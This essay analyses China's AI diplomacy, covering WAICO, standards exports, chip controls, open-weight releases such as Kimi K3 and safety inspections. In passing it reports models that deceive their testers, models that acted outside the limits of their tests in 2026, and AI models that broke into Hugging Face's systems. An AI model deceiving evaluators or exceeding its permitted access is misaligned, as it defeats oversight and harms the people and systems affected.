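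Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, thinks WAICO may not be mainly a body for setting norms. So far, it looks to her more like a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through models and infrastructure rather than documents. A wish for political control does not explain why Chinese experts now write about models that deceive their testers, since such a model might still give politically perfect answers.

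### Winning markets and dependence

The fullest Chinese version of the commercial explanation is *China's AI Gambit*, a June 2025 article by Liu, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen. Liu argues that the country whose AI the rest of the world adopts will be the leading AI power. His precedent is TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. The American government paid for its development, researchers released it in free software, and the US military required every computer on its network to switch to it on 1 January 1983. It became the world's standard, and American engineers ran the committees that developed it further.

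Liu wants China to repeat this in four steps:

1. Match the best American technology, so that foreign experts take Chinese AI seriously.
2. Publish models and tools, so that developers abroad build on them.
3. Ship products with Chinese standards already inside, so that buyers adopt the standards with the products.
4. Send Chinese engineers to work abroad and in international standards bodies.

He sees American tariffs and export controls as an opening because they make other countries look for a different supplier. A State Department spokesperson described a similar strategy more harshly, telling Semafor that Chinese promises of partnership "give way to dependency". China's embassy in Washington replied that AI does not belong to any single major country. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) finds that since 2023 China has added standards, training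 and governance to its exports of cables and networks.

If this explanation is right, China would match foreign buyers with Chinese sellers and promote common technical standards. It would join safety talks to reassure customers and regulators, but oppose limits that delayed its products. WAICO's matchmaking plans fit this explanation, as do the Cyberspace Administration's proposal to make AI agents from different countries work together and DeepSeek's new safety policy, which closely follows European categories of risk.

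Liu's comparison with the internet fits agents better than models. Two computers must follow the same rules to exchange data, so each new user of TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it. But two ministries can exchange documents even if they use different language models. Agents that follow different protocols may be unable to work together, so Chinese standards for agents could create lasting dependence.

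Publishing models is also a poor way to lock countries into Chinese technology. Tanzania's national fibre network is Chinese-built and financed by Chinese state loans, yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's information technology commission, told Semafor that he is developing a national model that start-ups can build using either Chinese or American models. Open weights do not guarantee profits either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may copy.

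China has followed some of Liu's advice and apparently ignored the rest. Liu recommended sending engineers abroad, but Beijing has reportedly tried to stop some from leaving, according to He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*. China's draft export controls on its own strongest closed models also suggest that it is not concerned only with markets.

### Escaping chip controls and isolation

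China needs foreign chips and knowledge, and its diplomacy may be a way to get them. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) name overcoming "development constraints and international isolation" as a practical goal. They trace the problem to 2015, when the United States stopped Intel and other companies from selling advanced processors to Chinese supercomputing laboratories.

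According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, and Xue Lan and two colleagues, argue in separate articles that Western "stigmatisation" of China and international rivalry obstruct cooperation. Many Chinese experts conclude that China should look for partners in the Global South and pay close attention to what those countries need. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says in The Strategist that China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips "because that is what it needs at this stage".

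If China's main aim were relief from export controls, it would recruit developing countries to criticise the controls, offer Washington safety cooperation in exchange for easing them, and lose interest if Washington refused. There is good evidence for the recruiting. In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, but it has also faced nuclear export controls itself, so it did not need China to suggest the argument.

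The evidence that China is using its cooperation to bargain for chips is mixed. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for his Washington visit. The Chinese contacts Graylin met in Shanghai most often asked the United States to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Some also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. But China has kept talking without any announced relief from these restrictions, so it has not yet made access to chips a condition of its cooperation.

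China's wish to avoid isolation explains some conduct that its wish for chips does not. Before the international network of AI safety institutes first met in 2024, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He says this is why some Chinese experts began pressing the government to create one. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) would not bring China chips, but it might have helped China get an invitation.

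### Concern about shared danger

The last explanation is that China talks about catastrophic risk because some of its leaders and scientists fear it. Singer and colleagues believe that Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng are genuinely worried, and that leaders have a practical reason to listen to them because a dangerous model might now come from a Chinese laboratory. China's internet controls keep most foreign models away from the public, but they would do little to prevent harm from an accident in Beijing or Hangzhou.

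Recent events support the argument. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026. GCSP finds that very different governments now worry about the four dangers that DeepSeek's policy covers, from cyberattacks to loss of control. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, argues that the two leading AI powers have the most to lose from unsafe AI, so they should cooperate on those risks.

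A government that feared catastrophic AI risk would restrain its own companies, report accidents and accept outside checks. It would also hesitate before letting the world download its strongest models, and would help poorer countries test the models they download. China's safety frameworks and its companies' recent precautions fit this description, but its refusal to sign the Seoul statement on risk thresholds, its lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk and the small place of safety in WAICO's plans do not.

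The timing of China's interest in AI safety has more than one possible explanation. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu gives a diplomatic reason in addition to the progress of Chinese models. She says credible global leadership requires China to engage with concerns that other countries share, especially in markets where it wants people to adopt its AI. That would have given China's leaders a reason to start talking about safety when they did, even if they had no fear of AI.

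### What the evidence cannot separate

Several explanations often predict the same act.

| What China did | Explanations that predict it | Explanations it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Backed the UN as the main channel | Sharing, state authority, isolation | None |
| Founded WAICO | Sharing, state authority, markets, isolation | None clearly |
| Allowed companies to publish strong models | Sharing, markets, isolation | Shared danger |
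| Declined the Seoul thresholds | State authority, markets | Shared danger |
| Agreed to an incident channel without relief on chips | Shared danger, sharing, isolation | Bargaining for chips |
| Drafted export controls on closed models | Shared danger, state authority | Sharing, markets |

WAICO and support for the UN are China's most visible achievements in AI diplomacy, but they are the weakest evidence of its motives. China would have wanted a Shanghai organisation full of developing countries whether it was motivated by generosity, a desire for control or its own isolation. Commentators who cite WAICO as proof of one motive are mostly relying on their own assumptions.

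The draft export controls are more informative, because China could lose customers and goodwill by imposing them. But their purpose is still ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, also writing for DigiChina, could not tell whether earlier reports of such controls reflected concern about dangerous models or a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad. Enforcement could help to show which, since officials would check what a model can do if they were worried about danger, and how hard it would be for a foreign competitor to build if they were worried about leaks.

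### How the strands help each other

Support from developing countries strengthens China's claim to a place wherever governments discuss AI. A Chinese diplomat who objects to a Western proposal can say that dozens of governments share the objection. Blablová and Basu both expect WAICO to help China organise this support at the UN.

Talks with Washington help China by confirming that it is one of the two powers that matter most. Seeing the United States take Chinese AI seriously enough to negotiate about it may reassure a minister choosing a supplier. The talks also let Xi look responsible beside Trump. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, a day after speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

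China's good AI models make both efforts possible. Chatham House argues that China's proposals for governing AI would have little influence without them. It cites a South China Morning Post count of nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many of those are repeat downloads by the same developers, but the figure still shows why other countries listen to China on AI.

China also adjusts its language to its audience. The Centre for Asian Affairs' *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a Polish study of Chinese speeches, finds that China presents AI at the UN as a "development equaliser" and mostly keeps the subject separate from its complaints about great-power rivalry. This makes it easier for a country such as Kenya to support China on AI without taking sides against the United States.

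The two efforts could bring each other practical benefits as well as status. At its launch, CnAISDA called on leading AI countries to help others build platforms for testing the safety of models. A laboratory in Nairobi, for example, could test Chinese and American models in Swahili. This would give Kenya more independence and might find faults that testers in Shanghai or London had missed, though China has not announced such a laboratory.

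### Kimi K3 and its audiences

The two efforts conflict most clearly over open weights, which spread useful and dangerous abilities together. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched just before WAIC in July 2026, is a good example because it is powerful, open and very large. Chatham House placed it among the top three models on one independent index.

A health ministry in a developing country wants a model that is cheap, adaptable to local languages and impossible for a foreign government to switch off. The last wish is reasonable, because in June 2026 American export controls suddenly cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Semafor reports that the decision disrupted companies and governments abroad.

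Western safety officials want such a model tested before release, and want its developer to be able to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Moonshot wants users and income, while Chinese security officials do not want to arm hackers who might attack China.

Nobody can recall Kimi K3 now, but China will face the same choice with its successors.

| What China could do | Effect on the ministry | Effect on misuse |
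|---|---|---|
| Let the company publish the weights at once | Permanent access and a choice of hosts | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Require it to remove dangerous training material first | Almost the same | Somewhat lower risk, but skilled users can retrain the model |
| Give defenders early access, then publish | A delay, but time to repair weak systems | Fewer unrepaired flaws for hackers; little help against other dangers |
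| Publish smaller models and keep the largest online | A model it can run itself, plus supervised access to the best one | The company can watch for misuse of the largest model and block it |
| Keep every version online | Cheap access that the supplier can cut off | The company can block misuse, but users lose the benefits of open weights |

The model's size makes the choice less stark. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, argues that a published model is still hard to use, because running it well and cheaply is difficult, as He reports. If Moonshot published only smaller versions of Kimi K3, a ministry that could not afford the chips for the largest one would lose little beyond the chance to have another company host it. Countries with powerful computers of their own, such as India and Kazakhstan, would lose more. The difficulty of running a large model also stops petty criminals, but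 not a hostile state or a gang that can rent servers.

Withholding weights can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. His company's business depends on open models, but the incident supports his argument as it applies to defence.

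Giving defenders early access looks like the best compromise for a model whose main danger is hacking. China could include security teams from developing countries, which would help them more than another seminar. Early access would work poorly for a model that could help someone design a biological virus, because a software update can't protect people from a disease. China would need a rule about when a company must not publish such a model at all, and it has not made one.

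China's incentives may change before its rules do. He thinks openness serves China while it is catching up, by winning users and reducing dependence on Western platforms. If Chinese companies took the lead, they would have more reason to protect their work. China might then present a decision made for profit as a safety measure.

### Who decides, and who may inspect

A private understanding with Washington would conflict with China's promise of an equal say for all countries. In March 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi rejected "the logic that the world can be run by major countries" and noted that more than 190 countries share the planet (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi*, 2026). The ministry's concept paper likewise says that global affairs should be "decided by all".

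The incident channel does not break this promise, because two governments that warn each other of accidents impose nothing on anyone else. Wang also said that major countries should carry more responsibility. An agreement about who may have the strongest models could break it. GCSP reports that Bessent spoke in May of a joint protocol to keep such models from terrorists and other "rogue actors". The governments have not announced one. If they tried to agree on one, the United States would almost certainly want to count the Iranian government as a rogue actor. Iran has signed up to WAICO, so China would have to disappoint either the United States or one of its own partners.

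China already benefits from one such arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it and four other countries as nuclear powers. Developing countries that share Yan's resentment of that treaty might wonder which side China would take in an AI version. If China and the US agreed on a definition of an AI incident, China could reduce this suspicion by bringing the definition to the UN's Global Dialogue in 2027, where other countries could amend it.

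Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international safety testing standard modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency also sends inspectors into member countries, which raises a different problem for Beijing. A foreign team examining an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory would learn commercial secrets and possibly military ones, and might publish a finding that Beijing disliked.

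Sovereignty does not rule out inspections, because a country can consent to them. China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. That treaty applies the same rules to every member, whereas China would see an AI scheme run by Western safety institutes as supervision by rivals.

Under a less intrusive method suggested at one of the WAIC sessions Graylin attended, each country would keep its own laws but use shared tests and recognise the others' results. Open weights would help, since British or Kenyan testers can rerun a test in their own countries on a published Chinese model but not on a closed American one. Other countries would still have to either inspect unreleased models or take the results on trust.

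### One policy or several?

There may be no single planner directing both efforts, although the phrase "two-pronged diplomacy" suggests one. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, notes that China's official policy documents do not use the term "AI diplomacy". Qiao-Franco and van Beek call Chinese policymaking on AI "highly contested".

China sent officials from different parts of the government to Bletchley, Geneva and Paris and to the 2026 talks with Washington. Some of these choices suited the occasion, but they also meant that officials who had learned from one set of talks often did not lead the next. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to control China's AI safety institute.

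Companies do not always know what officials are planning. In July 2026, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no pressure to stop publishing their models, while news outlets reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access. Graylin thought the laboratories might be uninformed, the agencies divided or the proposed limits narrow. The draft controls that followed in October exempted published models, which supports the view that the limits were narrow. Central and local governments also want shares in AI start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership makes foreign customers suspicious.

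There is evidence of coordination too. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders quietly gave the National Development and Reform Commission the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. He does not know how well this arrangement works. But the commission wrote the 2026 plan for cooperation with developing countries and, he was told, oversees CnAISDA, so it has a part in both efforts. He Lifeng once ran the commission, and a protégé of his runs it now. The Foreign Ministry has also made the head of its arms control department its coordinator for AI.

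At the Politburo session on AI in April 2025, China's top leaders called both for early warning of AI risks and for helping the Global South improve its technology, a goal the Carnegie Endowment also highlights. Xi raised both subjects again in Shanghai. This suggests that the leaders set both aims and leave agencies and companies to pursue them, often without deciding what to do when they conflict.

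Foreign governments should be careful about treating one agency's action as a message from China as a whole. A promise from trade negotiators to report accidents may mean little if the internet regulator has not agreed to pass the reports on.
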